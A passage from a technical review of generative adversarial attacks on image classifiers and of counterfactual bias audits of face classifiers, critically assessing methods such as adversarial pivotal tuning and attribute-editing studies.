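The term penalises differences between the images that the original and retuned generators make from $w_r$. The generator therefore learns to reproduce the photograph at the pivot while its outputs for nearby latent codes change little.

ImageNet photographs are harder to invert than portraits because they vary much more. *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) trained a larger StyleGAN on all of ImageNet and inverted ImageNet's validation photographs by searching for a style code alone. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 13.5 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about 21% of the range from black to white. BigGAN, the generator behind the semantic-feature attacks, did worse, at 10.8 decibels, or about 29%. With pivotal tuning, StyleGAN-XL could invert photographs almost exactly.

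### Adding a classifier to the loss

Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, turned this editing method into an attack. They start with an ImageNet photograph that the classifier $C$ labels correctly. In the first stage, 1,000 search steps find the style code $w_p$ and the accompanying noise values, which control fine random detail, that best reproduce the photograph with StyleGAN-XL. The second stage freezes both and tunes the generator's weights to minimise

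$$L_{\text{APT}} = L_{pt} + L_R + \lambda_{CE}\, L_{CE}\big(c_{\text{any}},\, C(x_p)\big) + \lambda_{PG} \sum_l \log\big(1 - D_l(x_p)\big)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction and locality losses from the portrait method. The third is the fooling loss, the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and a randomly chosen wrong class, $c_{\text{any}}$. Targeting a wrong class gave more stable results than pushing the output away from the right one. The last term uses StyleGAN-XL's discriminators $D_l$, and falls as they score the image as more likely to be a real photograph.

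The fooling loss is not negligible, even though the weights $\lambda_{CE}$ and $\lambda_{PG}$ are only 0.01 and 0.005. If the classifier gives the wrong class a confidence of 0.005%, the cross-entropy is about 10, which adds about 0.1 to the total after weighting by $\lambda_{CE}$. That is half of 0.2, the maximum distance $L_{pt}$ that Christensen and colleagues allow between the photograph and the edited image.

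They describe a rule that stops the tuning whenever $L_{pt}$ reaches 0.2. An ordinary inversion probably starts further away, given the distance of 0.40 for portraits, so the tuning presumably has to bring the image within the limit before the rule can apply. They chose 0.2 because the class did not appear to change at that distance. At 0.3 and 0.4 the images lost detail; for example, a butterfly could lose its antennae. The procedure takes about five minutes per image.

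In portrait editing, the locality term preserves the generator for other edits. APT uses each retuned generator for only one image, so the term's main purpose there is probably to keep the weights from drifting too far.

### Attacks that move only the latent code

Song and colleagues searched for a latent code whose image fooled a classifier, without changing the generator. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, did the same with StyleGAN's style values $y$ and noise values $\eta$. At each step they update the style by

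$$y \leftarrow y - \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_y\, J(F(g(y, \eta)),\, t)\big)$$

where $g$ is the generator, $F$ the classifier, $J$ its loss, and $t$ the wrong class they aim for. They update the noise in the same way with a different step size, and usually need 2 to 10 steps. Changing the noise gives barely visible differences, while changing the style alters colours or poses and can even add or remove objects. Moving only some of the layers determines whether the changes are coarse or fine.

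Most of their images start as random samples from the generator, which need no inversion. They can also start from a photograph, but then the result depends on how well the generator reproduces it. This is a serious limitation on ImageNet, where the closest match may already look quite different from the photograph. It matters less for portraits, which Poursaeed and colleagues say their generator reproduces well.

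To see what each part of APT contributes, Christensen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time for seven photographs. They compared each edited image with its original using CLIP's internal representation of the two, where 100 is a perfect match:

| Version | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Full APT | 91.6 |
| Without the fooling loss | 92.9 |
| Without the reconstruction loss | 87.1 |
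| Without the realism loss | 71.0 |
| Latent code moved, generator fixed | 63.9 |

Moving only the latent code gave the least similar images, and according to the paper they no longer showed the original class. This supports tuning the weights, although the sample is small. The disadvantage for diagnosis is that a retuned generator may be able to produce faint patterns that affect the classifier but mean nothing to a person, whereas a fixed generator can produce only the kinds of image it learned to make. The perceptual and realism losses discourage such patterns but don't rule them out.

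### Accuracy on the edited images

Christensen and colleagues attacked two classifiers that other researchers had designed to be robust. The first, PRIME-ResNet50, is a ResNet50 trained on images with many artificial distortions, and the second, FAN-ViT, is a vision transformer. They edited 3,000 ImageNet validation images, three per class, separately for each classifier.

| | PRIME-ResNet50 | FAN-ViT |
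|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy on APT images | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Mean confidence in the right class, photographs | 69.7% | 62.4% |
| Mean confidence in the right class, APT images | 23.4% | 44.7% |

(One table in a later version of the paper gives 54.0% for PRIME-ResNet50 on APT images, but the other tables and the text give 57.7%.)

The drops are 19.4 and 21.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of the images that each classifier had labelled correctly. In a separate comparison that matched the size of the changes, the paper reports a 33.7% success rate for APT against PRIME-ResNet50. By either measure, APT failed on most of the photographs. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack that makes small changes to the pixels, reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. APT is therefore a poor choice if the only goal is to cause as many errors as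 possible. It may be useful for diagnosis because people may be able to see what has changed.

Besides accuracy, the team measured how closely the edited images as a set resemble real photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of two sets of images in a network's feature space, and a lower value means a closer match. The FID between APT images and the photographs they came from was 19.9, compared with 26.0 between two unrelated sets of real photographs. This suggests that APT images are realistic as a group, but it does not show that each one still belongs to its original class.

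### Whether people still see the same class

A study with 25 people and 40 photographs tested directly which class people saw in the images. Different groups labelled the photographs, the APT images, and images from two versions of an older attack from *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Christensen and colleagues ran both versions with StyleGAN-XL. One moves the latent code, and the other adds pixel changes to the generator's reconstruction. They also tried their own method with a diffusion model instead of StyleGAN-XL.

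| Images | Labelled correctly by people |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 95% |
| APT | 90% |
| APT with a diffusion model | 85% |
| Older attack, pixel changes | 42.5% |
| Older attack, latent code | 12.5% |

People mislabelled more than half of the images produced by the older pixel attack, even though small pixel changes rarely alter what people see in a photograph. Many of the plain StyleGAN-XL reconstructions that the attack started from had probably already lost the class. The comparison with APT therefore partly measures the quality of the inversion, not only which attack better preserves the class.

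The latent-code version had a better FID than the pixel version (50.9 against 63.6), but people recognised far fewer of its images, so FID cannot replace a human check.

People's accuracy fell by 5 points from photographs to APT images, compared with 19.4 points for PRIME-ResNet50. The difference is large, but 5% of 40 is only two images. A second part of the study gives more useful evidence, because it records people's judgements and the classifier's labels for the same images. Christensen and colleagues showed participants a photograph with its class, then the edited version, and asked whether the class was the same:

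| Majority of people | Classifier kept its label | Classifier changed its label |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 25 | 13 |
| Different class | 1 | 1 |

The classifier changed its label on 14 images, and most people thought the class was unchanged in 13 of them. An attack succeeds only if the classifier disagrees with people, so these 13 are real errors, and loss of the class seems to explain little of the drop. But seeing the photograph and its class first makes the edited version easier to recognise, so this is a weaker test than asking for a label with no hint. Participants also found the images only moderately realistic, rating them 3.55 out of 5 on average.

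### How much of the drop comes from reconstruction

An error on an APT image may come from an imperfect reconstruction rather than from the fooling loss. A sham edit, a control that repeats the process without the change under study, could separate these causes. Here, that would mean repeating the tuning on the same 3,000 photographs without the fooling loss and measuring accuracy again. Christensen and colleagues do not report such a test at scale.

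They do report it for the seven photographs in the ablation, but inconsistently. According to the main text, only one of the seven fooled PRIME-ResNet50 without the fooling loss, but the figure caption states that all but one did. The main text is probably right, because it later repeats that these images could not fool the classifier.

The difference greatly affects how much of the 19.4 points reconstruction accounts for. All seven images fooled the classifier with the full method. At a success rate of about one third, this would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times, so the team evidently selected the seven from successful attacks. Reconstruction accounts for about 3 points if one in seven successful attacks would have worked without the fooling loss, and about 17 if six in seven would have. Seven selected images are too few for a good estimate even if the main text is right.

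PRIME-ResNet50 scored 60.1% on the images tuned to fool FAN-ViT, only 2.4 points above its score on the images tuned to fool PRIME-ResNet50 itself. RegNet, which neither attack targeted, fell from 83.7% to 53.0% on the FAN-ViT images, a larger drop than FAN-ViT's own. These results could mean that the classifiers share weaknesses that the attack exploits, or that the retuned generator made photographs harder to recognise in general.

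The fooling loss still strongly affected the classifier it targeted, even though much of the accuracy drop may have another cause. PRIME-ResNet50's mean confidence in the correct class was 23.4% on the images made to fool it and 52.3% on those made to fool FAN-ViT.

A related problem occurs in purification, a defence that passes an image through a generative model to remove adversarial noise before classification. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that a diffusion model can make a classifier mislabel new images it would otherwise have labelled correctly. The paper suggests that this happens because the set of images the diffusion model can reproduce well differs from the set the classifier can recognise. These errors occur without an attack, so a generator that makes realistic pictures may still cause misclassification when it reconstructs an image.

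The attack can instead start from the reconstructions. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* did this by projecting ImageNet photographs onto the range of images that a StyleGAN can make and using the results as a dataset. Measuring a classifier on these images before and after an attack keeps the initial reconstruction error out of the comparison. However, the test no longer uses real photographs, and some reconstructions may not show the intended class, as people's labels for the older attacks suggest.

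### A score or a diagnosis

APT made some edits that are easy to name, such as removing a mantis's eye, changing the colour of a crab's tail, turning one type of race car into another, erasing the writing on a spaceship, and removing some ropes. PRIME-ResNet50 predicted a different label after each edit, although the true class had not changed. This might suggest that the network relies on eyes to recognise mantises, or on writing to recognise spaceships.

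However, the edit a person notices may not be the one that causes the error. A generator might fail to reproduce details such as writing, ropes or a small eye even when it isn't trying to fool the classifier. In the ablation, the similarity to the original was 92.9 without the fooling loss and 91.6 with it, so most of the measured difference from the photograph was present without that loss. Christensen and colleagues do not say whether the mantis's eye also disappears in a plain reconstruction. If it does, the missing eye cannot by itself explain why the classifier fails on the adversarial image but not on the reconstruction.

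Other images fool the classifier without any identifiable edit. The researchers saw no clear manipulation in one picture they made to fool FAN-ViT. The classifier makes a real error on such an image if people still recognise the class, but the image is as uninformative as the static-like changes that Szegedy and colleagues found. The network may be responding to a faint pattern in the generated image, and a more realistic generator would not necessarily remove that pattern.

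APT may not make the same edit again, even when the edit is easy to name. The semantic-feature attack searches for one feature that works across many photographs, while APT runs a new search for each photograph and aims at a random wrong class. When APT was run five times on each photograph with different random seeds, under the usual limit of 0.2 on perceptual distance from the original, the resulting images differed from one another by an average of 0.2. Removing a mantis's eye might therefore be one of several edits that fool the classifier on that photograph, and it tells us little about other mantises.

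As reported, APT mostly measures how often a classifier fails when a generator may change a photograph by a limited amount. The individual images suggest hypotheses about why it fails. To diagnose a failure on mantises, one would have to collect many photographs of them, remove only the eyes from half, and check whether the error rate rises. Removing a similar patch of background from the other half would control for the editing. If the eyes matter, the experiment would identify a failure mode that does not depend on APT.

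Fine-tuning also did little to reveal a specific fault. Christensen and colleagues made APT versions of 50,000 training photographs, trained PRIME-ResNet50 further on them, and then attacked the fine-tuned network again. Its accuracy on the new APT images was 60.2%, up only slightly from 57.7% before fine-tuning. If a few recurring faults had caused most of the errors, one might expect training on 50,000 examples to correct more of them, although the new attack could find different weaknesses. Even this small gain may have come from the network getting used to StyleGAN-XL's reconstructions rather than learning about the adversarial edits.

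Training on all three kinds of attack that the team tried gave 56.5% accuracy on APT images, slightly below the original network. Poursaeed and colleagues had more success training on latent-code attacks. They mixed equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images throughout training, and report higher accuracy on ordinary images and greater robustness to other attacks. Such training can improve a classifier, but the improvement does not show which feature caused the errors.

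### Attacks with diffusion models

Later attacks mostly replace the GAN with a diffusion model and influence the image while it is forming. *ScoreAdv* (2025) adds a push towards the wrong class at each step. The diffusion model first produces a slightly less noisy image $\bar{x}_{t-1}$, and the attack then changes it using the gradient from the classifier $f$. In simplified form:

$$x_{t-1} = \bar{x}_{t-1} + s\, \nabla \log p_f(y_{\text{target}} \mid \bar{x}_{t-1})$$

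The number $s$ sets the strength of the push. Image generators use nearly the same formula, called classifier guidance, to produce a picture of a requested class. A strong enough push may therefore produce a picture that really shows the target class, and the classifier would then be right, so it is especially important to check the attack's images.

*NatADiff* (2025) carries a similar risk. According to *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), it steers the diffusion model towards the region where the source and target classes meet, so that its adversarial images also fool other classifiers. For a bee and a fly, that region might contain insects with features of both. People could reasonably disagree about which insect such a picture shows, so an error on it would be weak evidence of a fault in the classifier.

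Fazlija and colleagues found that papers on unrestricted attacks often lack a precise definition of success. They count the class as preserved if altering the image does not change the label people most often give it. This criterion requires an original image, so it does not cover pictures generated from scratch. It also allows the altered image to be ambiguous. If all 25 participants call the original a bee and only 13 say the same about the altered image, the most common label has not changed, but the picture has become much harder to recognise. Reporting the share of participants who chose that label for each image would reveal this.

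*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* tries to preserve the image's class by putting the misleading content in a separate element, the carrier, so that the subject stays recognisable. It starts with a picture in which the subject and the carrier are in different places, then resumes the diffusion process from an intermediate state to create the attack. This is similar to the bee and the traffic light, and it raises the question of a second correct answer again. If the carrier comes to resemble the target class, the classifier's label could be defensible.

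## Pasted faces and edited facial attributes

Researchers can use faces to test a model in two ways. They can add a face to a scene and check whether the model's predictions about everything else change, as they did when the elephant was added to the living room. They can also change one attribute of a face, such as hair length, and check whether the model's prediction about that face changes.

### A face added to a scene

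SNAFUE pasted an image of a young child next to a bicycle built for two, which changed the label to "tricycle". This result does not show whether the child's face mattered, or whether a child who looked different would have had the same effect.

Casper and colleagues found a more troubling association with their semantic-feature attack. When the target class was "bikini", the optimised features resembled a particular type of skin. The researchers call this association undesirable, but they did not test it by pasting in photographs of people, and they report no error rate. They also note that simpler tools for visualising what a class responds to could have found it. Photographs of bikinis presumably show a lot of bare skin, so a network could easily learn the link. It would do most harm if the network mislabelled some people more often than others.

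An experiment could test this by pasting photographs of people with different skin tones into the same scenes. The people would wear ordinary clothes and be matched for pose and amount of visible skin. The difference in how often the network outputs "bikini" would measure the effect of skin tone. A blank patch with the same outline would serve as a sham edit.

### Finding and following a direction

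Changing one attribute of a face follows the same logic as a hiring experiment that Shukla describes. Faculty members judged résumés for a laboratory manager job that were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer. They were more likely to favour John, and the name must have caused the difference because nothing else varied. Changing one attribute of a face is harder, because a face's attributes are not separate entries like the name on a résumé.

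In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) used a GAN to edit facial attributes and test a network that decides whether a face is smiling. They trained both the network and the GAN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, such as "young" and "heavy make-up".

To find the latent direction for heavy make-up, the team first trained an encoder, a network that estimates the latent code of an image. It gave them 800 codes for photographs with heavy make-up and 800 for photographs without. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups, which amounts to finding a flat boundary between them in latent space. The direction $d$ is the vector of length one at right angles to that boundary. Following it means generating

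$$G(z + \lambda d), \quad -1 \le \lambda \le 1$$

where $G$ is the generator and $z$ the code of the starting face. Positive values of $\lambda$ add make-up and negative values remove it. The team made sure that smiles were equally common in both groups, since otherwise the direction might have included a smile. They measured the effect on the smile classifier $f$ as the average change in its score:

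$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z + d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

Opposite changes caused by an edit could cancel out in this average, so the team also counted the faces that switched from "not smiling" to "smiling" separately from those that switched the other way.

The classifier was 89.3% accurate on CelebA photographs, and its accuracy was similar with and without heavy make-up (90.2% and 88.7%). But on faces with heavy make-up, it labelled more of the unsmiling faces as smiling (19.0%, compared with 12.3% without) and missed fewer of the smiles (4.1%, compared with 9.8%). Make-up may not have caused these differences, because celebrities who wear it differ from the others in many ways.

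Edits to make-up, apparent age, blond hair and stubble in the generated faces each changed some of the classifier's answers. Denton and colleagues thought the mouths looked almost identical before and after the edits, but they relied on their own judgement and left a larger test with other people for later. The make-up edit also changed hairstyles and sometimes added or removed a beard. If an answer changed after this edit, the classifier responded to some part of the edit, but not necessarily to the make-up.

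### When one edit changes two things

Entanglement of this kind has a simple geometric cause. Suppose $n_g$ is the direction for apparent gender and $n_h$ the direction for hair length, both of length one. A step of size one along $n_g$ changes the hair-length score by

$$n_g \cdot n_h$$

which is zero only if the directions are at right angles. They usually are not, because long hair is more common among the women in the training photographs. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, saw the result when they edited hair length: faces with shorter hair also looked more masculine. The product is the same in either order, so an edit meant to change apparent gender should also tend to change hair length.

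An invented example shows how this can mislead an audit. A smile classifier misses 5% of smiles on faces with short hair and 15% on faces with long hair, regardless of apparent gender. An auditor generates 1,000 smiling faces that look like men, then edits each one to look like a woman. Most of the edits also lengthen the hair.

| Hair length, as rated by people | Smiles missed, faces that look like men | Smiles missed, faces that look like women |
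|---|---|---|
| Short | 45 of 900 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Long | 15 of 100 (15%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| All faces | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

*(Invented figures.)*

An auditor who saw only the bottom row would conclude that looking like a woman more than doubles the error rate. If people rate the hair length in every image, the auditor can compare faces with similar hair, and the difference disappears. The auditor could also generate four versions of each face, one for every combination of apparent gender and hair length. Half the faces in each gender group would then have long hair, and the error rate would be 10% in both groups.

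The bottom row still matters because, if the women who use the system have long hair as often as the women in the table, it will miss more of their smiles. But the remedy would be to train it on more photos of smiling people with long hair, of any gender. Adding photos of short-haired women would do little.

### Matched sets of synthetic faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues used both corrections. They generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, and asked people to rate each one for gender, skin colour, age, hair length and other attributes. They found the directions from these ratings because labels from a classifier would bring in that classifier's own biases. They then adjusted each direction to be at right angles to the boundary vectors of the other attributes. With only hair length and gender, the adjusted hair direction is

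$$v_h = n_h - (n_h \cdot n_g)\, n_g$$

Moving along $v_h$ leaves the linear gender score unchanged, since $v_h \cdot n_g = 0$. In the paper's examples, shortening the hair no longer made the faces look more masculine.

The team made 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each image on each attribute, and these ratings replaced the intended values, so an image meant to show a woman counted as a man if people saw a man. Including the ratings of the first 5,000 faces, the study used 520,000 judgements, which cost 1.2 cents each. The team removed images that looked fake or ambiguous and images of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 of the 8,000. Many sets were therefore probably incomplete, so the comparison relies partly on statistical adjustment.

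They tested two ResNet-50 networks that classify faces as male or female, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a more racially balanced dataset. For comparison, they used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of portraits of politicians from Scandinavian and African countries. An earlier study had tested three commercial gender classifiers on this benchmark and found the highest error rates for dark-skinned women. Both ResNet-50 networks showed the same pattern on the portraits.

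On the synthetic faces, both networks again made more errors on women than on men, but skin colour had a negligible effect. Women with short hair had higher error rates than women with longer hair. To separate the attributes, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{error})}{1 - P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Each $x_j$ is 1 if a face has attribute $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_j$ estimates that attribute's effect with the others held constant. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects.

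Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to hair. Very few light-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits have short hair, so errors caused by short hair mostly affect dark-skinned women. The portraits suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while the experiment suggests adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

The evidence that skin colour is unimportant is weaker than the evidence about hair. When the generator changed a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated, so the analysis could not correct for them. If the classifiers used earrings to recognise dark-skinned women, the earrings could have hidden errors that the classifiers would otherwise have made. The edits also often gave men a beard along with longer hair, which probably explains why long hair did not raise the error rate for men. Beards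 had been rated, so the analysis could correct for them. The team did not run the commercial systems on the synthetic faces, so the experiment does not show that hair length explains those systems' errors.

### Perceived attributes and identities

One objection to these audits is that a generator cannot change anybody's gender or race. Denton and colleagues left CelebA's "male" attribute unedited for this reason. The label allows only two values, and the celebrities in the dataset show a narrow range of gender expression. Moving an image along the attribute's direction would change features that people conventionally read as masculine or feminine, and presenting the result as a change of gender could reinforce that convention. They recommend editing only visible characteristics, such as a beard. They also cite critics who argue that race and gender cannot vary while everything else about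 a person stays fixed.

Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that their synthetic faces have no gender identity, since the faces don't belong to real people. They use "gender" to mean what a casual observer reports seeing, much as people call Michelangelo's *David* male although it is a block of marble. This definition is reasonable for their purpose because a gender classifier also uses only appearance.

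Using perceived gender as the correct label limits what the audit can find. If people see a short-haired woman as a man and the classifier does too, the audit counts a correct answer, although the woman would call it an error. The team also removed faces whose gender people found ambiguous. Among real people, these may be the faces for which perceived gender most often differs from identity. The results therefore show how classifiers treat faces that clearly look male or female to observers, but provide little evidence about errors on people whose gender observers misread.

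### Judging whether two faces match

Face recognition raises the problem of perception in another form, because the correct answer depends on identity. A recognition model decides whether two photographs show the same person. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) tested three such models with synthetic faces, which have no true identity.

The researchers chose 100 starting faces and edited each to look like a man and a woman of three racial groups: White, Black and East Asian. They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of these 600 faces, which gave 10,200 images. From these they built 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same apparent race and gender. Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the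 two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five to decide whether the pair counted as a match.

A face recognition model can reject two images of the same person or accept images of two different people. Making the model stricter reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so Liang and colleagues compared the groups over a range of settings. All three models had the lowest error rates on White faces. When age varied, all three did worst on Black men, and when pose varied, one did markedly worse on Black women. Differences between men and women were less consistent. The results are plotted as curves, so the order of the groups is clearer than the size of the gaps.

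This is consistent with the negligible effect of skin colour in the earlier experiment, because the tasks differ and an edit of apparent race can change the shape of a face as well as its colour.

The human judgements are the weakest part of the design. People are better at telling apart faces from their own demographic group, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that the raters came from different parts of the world. If the raters were less reliable on Black and East Asian faces, some of the models' apparent errors would actually be mistakes by the raters. The ratings looked similar across groups, which counts against this explanation. The raters may also have relied on hairstyles, which barely change between versions of the same face, but the trends were similar when the team removed the hair. Unlike Balakrishnan and colleagues, the team also used a classifier's labels to find the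 directions for race and gender, although people then checked the resulting faces.

### Attributes named in words

All these audits need labelled images or human ratings to find a direction. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, replaced them with text. The user types a list of attributes, and CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, supplies the directions. For eyeglasses, the program subtracts CLIP's representation of "a face" from its representation of "a face with eyeglasses". It then converts the difference into a change $\Delta s$ in the style values of a StyleGAN generator. With several attributes, the edited image is

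$$\hat{x} = G\Big(s + \sum_i w_i \frac{\Delta s_i}{\|\Delta s_i\|}\Big)$$

where $s$ holds the style values of the original face and $w_i$ is the strength of edit $i$.

An optimiser chooses the strengths to push the model under test away from its original answer. Two other terms in the loss preserve the overall structure of the image and the attribute that the model is supposed to judge. When the model detects eyeglasses, for example, the attribute term penalises adding or removing a pair. The search can change a face only along the directions that the user named, whereas adversarial pivotal tuning can change almost anything about a photograph.

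To rank the attributes, the program optimises each one separately and averages the absolute change in the model's output:

$$h_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,|f(x) - f(\hat{x}_i)|$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the most damaging edit it found for attribute $i$. A high score does not always indicate a fault. A classifier that separates cats from dogs was very sensitive to vertical pupils, which is reasonable because cats have them and dogs do not. A classifier of apparent age was more likely to label a face as older when the edit shortened the hair or made the expression less joyful, and those associations are harder to defend.

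Luo and colleagues checked the ranking on classifiers with known biases. They trained one age classifier on 10,000 young people with bangs (hair over the forehead), 10,000 older people without, and only 100 people from each of the other two combinations. As expected, bangs received the highest score. Bangs also ranked first with an alternative generator, trained on labelled photographs to keep attributes separate, but the other attributes scored lower. Luo and colleagues suggest that this generator entangled attributes less. If so, some of the smaller scores from the text-based method come from its edits rather than from the classifier.

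In a study with 34 participants, about 91% to 94% of answers agreed that the edited face still had the original attribute, so most of the changes in the classifiers' answers are probably real errors. When the search could edit five attributes, it changed the age classifier's answer on 62% of faces. Adding beard, smile and lipstick raised this to 91%. The classifier was the same in both cases, so these percentages depend on how many attributes the search can edit as much as on how weak the classifier is.

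Training on the edited faces raised the share of them on which the age classifier kept its answer from 9% to 96%, while its accuracy on CelebA stayed at about 86%. Training on the output of adversarial pivotal tuning had helped far less, perhaps because a short list of named edits is easier to learn. However, the test used the same kinds of edit as the training, so it does not show that the classifier would resist other kinds. Shukla's 2025 thesis also uses adversarial edits of chosen attributes to reduce bias in vision models, and extends counterfactual comparisons to text-to-image models.

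The main weakness of Luo and colleagues' method is that it relies on CLIP to supply the edit directions, to help hold the judged attribute constant, and to check whether an edit changed anything else. They assume that CLIP is unbiased. If CLIP associates lipstick with youth, an edit that adds lipstick may also make the face look younger, and a check with CLIP might not reveal it. Asking people to rate the edited faces for every attribute on the list, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did, would be a more independent check.

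## Edits chosen by text prompt or experimental design

In the face study by Luo and colleagues, the user typed a list of attributes and CLIP turned the words into edits. Text-to-image generators extend this to almost any scene, so an experimenter can generate pictures of flies on flowers or crayfish in nets and run them through a classifier. The description "a fly on a flower" is a hypothesis that anyone can read before the test begins. However, the search covers only what a person or a language model suggests, and few people would have suggested coloured circles as a reason for mistaking a bee for a fly.

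### Captions as hypotheses

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, took their descriptions from the errors themselves. They asked Imagen, a text-to-image model, for "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" many times over, ran the pictures through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and kept the ones it got wrong. Flamingo, a captioning model, then described these errors in short sentences, for example that the fly is in focus, that it is on a yellow flower and that the background is green. Each caption $z$ for a class $y$ is a hypothesis. To test it, they generated new images from the caption and checked whether the classifier $f$ failed on them more often than on images generated from the class name alone:

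$$P\big(f(x) \neq y \mid z, y\big) > P\big(f(x) \neq y \mid y\big)$$

Finally, the program tried each sentence of the caption separately and dropped adjectives, which reduced the description of the flies to "it is on a flower". The team ignored near misses, where the network's three most likely labels included the right class or a close relative of it in WordNet.

They picked three classes at random and chose one wrong label for each:

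| Class and wrong label | Added description | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat as snow leopard | green background | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly as bee | on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish as chainlink fence | in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

The paper reports the last two as 497-fold and 3,721-fold increases. The ratios are large mostly because the starting rates are tiny, and the network still answered "bee" for fewer than 1% of the flies on flowers. The team generated images until they had 20 errors of the chosen kind, which took 9.1 million images for the first rate in the table. Because each rate is based on 20 errors, a ratio could easily be off by a third, but that hardly matters for a 497-fold increase.

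A bigger concern is whether the pictures show what the prompt asked for. In a check of 2,000 images from 200 classes, Imagen generated the wrong class 3.95% of the time and something from a different WordNet family 1.45% of the time. Both figures are higher than the 0.72% of fly images that were classified as bees. Only one class, porcupine, was systematically wrong, so Imagen's error rate for flies may be much lower than the average. But if a prompt for a fly on a flower sometimes produces a bee, "bee" is the correct answer for that image. Wiles and colleagues do not report having people label the images used to measure the classifier's errors.

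The generator also has biases. About 9% of its crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 in nature. Its flies seem unusually easy to recognise, since the ResNet-50 failed on 0.48% of them but on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test photographs. The rates in the table therefore apply to Imagen's pictures and could be quite different for photographs.

These habits also limit what the search can find. The researchers came up with another setting themselves, Persian cats in snow. The network misclassified these images as "snow leopard" five times as often as it did those with the green background that the program had found, and its total error rate rose from 0.64% to 8.15%. The program starts from errors on images generated with the class name alone, so it is unlikely to discover a problem with snow if the generator rarely puts Persian cats in snow when the prompt doesn't mention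 it.

### Checking the descriptions on photographs

Repeating the test with a second generator gives some protection against the quirks of the first. In images from DALL·E 2, the ResNet-50 labelled none of 30 flies "bee" when the prompt gave only the class name, and nine of 30 when the prompt added the flower. Photographs are a better test, and Wiles and colleagues used Google Image Search to find 30 for each of four queries. Adding "on flower" raised the number of flies labelled "bee" from zero to two, and adding "in net" raised the number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" from zero to four.

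With so few errors, luck is hard to rule out. If flowers made no difference, both bee errors would fall among the flower photographs about one time in four. All four fence errors would fall among the net photographs about one time in 18 if nets made no difference.

The appendix has a larger check. The team found descriptions for 36 further pairs of classes, downloaded the first 100 search results for each prompt, and tested them on five ResNet-50s. The failure recurred in six of the 36 pairs:

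| Class and wrong label | Added description | Photographs without it | Photographs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep as snowplow | parked in the snow | 5.8% | 21.9% |
| Robin as hummingbird | flying | 1.1% | 10.3% |
| African chameleon as agama | orange and white, holding a stick | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Lighthouse as submarine | on a small island at the horizon | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Lighter as candle | with a flame | 0.7% | 2.6% |
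| Scorpion as crayfish | on a person's hand | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The increase for scorpions is smaller than the variation between the five networks, but the other five increases are reasonably convincing. For the remaining 30 pairs, no photograph received the wrong label being tested, with or without the description.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs for the failures to show up. That is plausible for the many pairs that failed on around 1% of generated images. But six of the 30 pairs failed on more than 12%, including white, fluffy feather boas labelled "Maltese dog" (42%) and white envelopes with a red dot labelled "ping-pong ball" (75%). At a rate of 12%, the chance of seeing no error in 100 matching photographs is less than 1 in 100,000. Either the search returned few photographs that fitted the description, or the error depends on how Imagen draws these objects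 or on the particular network that the team first tested. Looking through the photographs would have shown whether they fitted.

The team also searched the training data for the source of some errors. A vision transformer had labelled a generated image of a mushroom "snail". The ten training images closest to it in the model's representation all showed snails, and they shared features with the generated image, such as a human hand in the background. The closest training images of mushrooms had no such features. This suggests that the model had learned to associate hands with snails. Adding a hand to photographs of mushrooms would test this directly.

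### Editing a photograph through its caption

A picture generated from a new prompt differs from the old one in many ways besides the intended change. In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) start from a photograph and try to change one thing in it. BLIP-2, a captioning model, first describes the photograph. A language model then rewrites one part of the caption: the subject, the object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (for example, "a photo" becomes "a painting"). Stable Diffusion then inverts the photograph and regenerates it from the new caption, reusing some internal values from the original to keep the layout the same.

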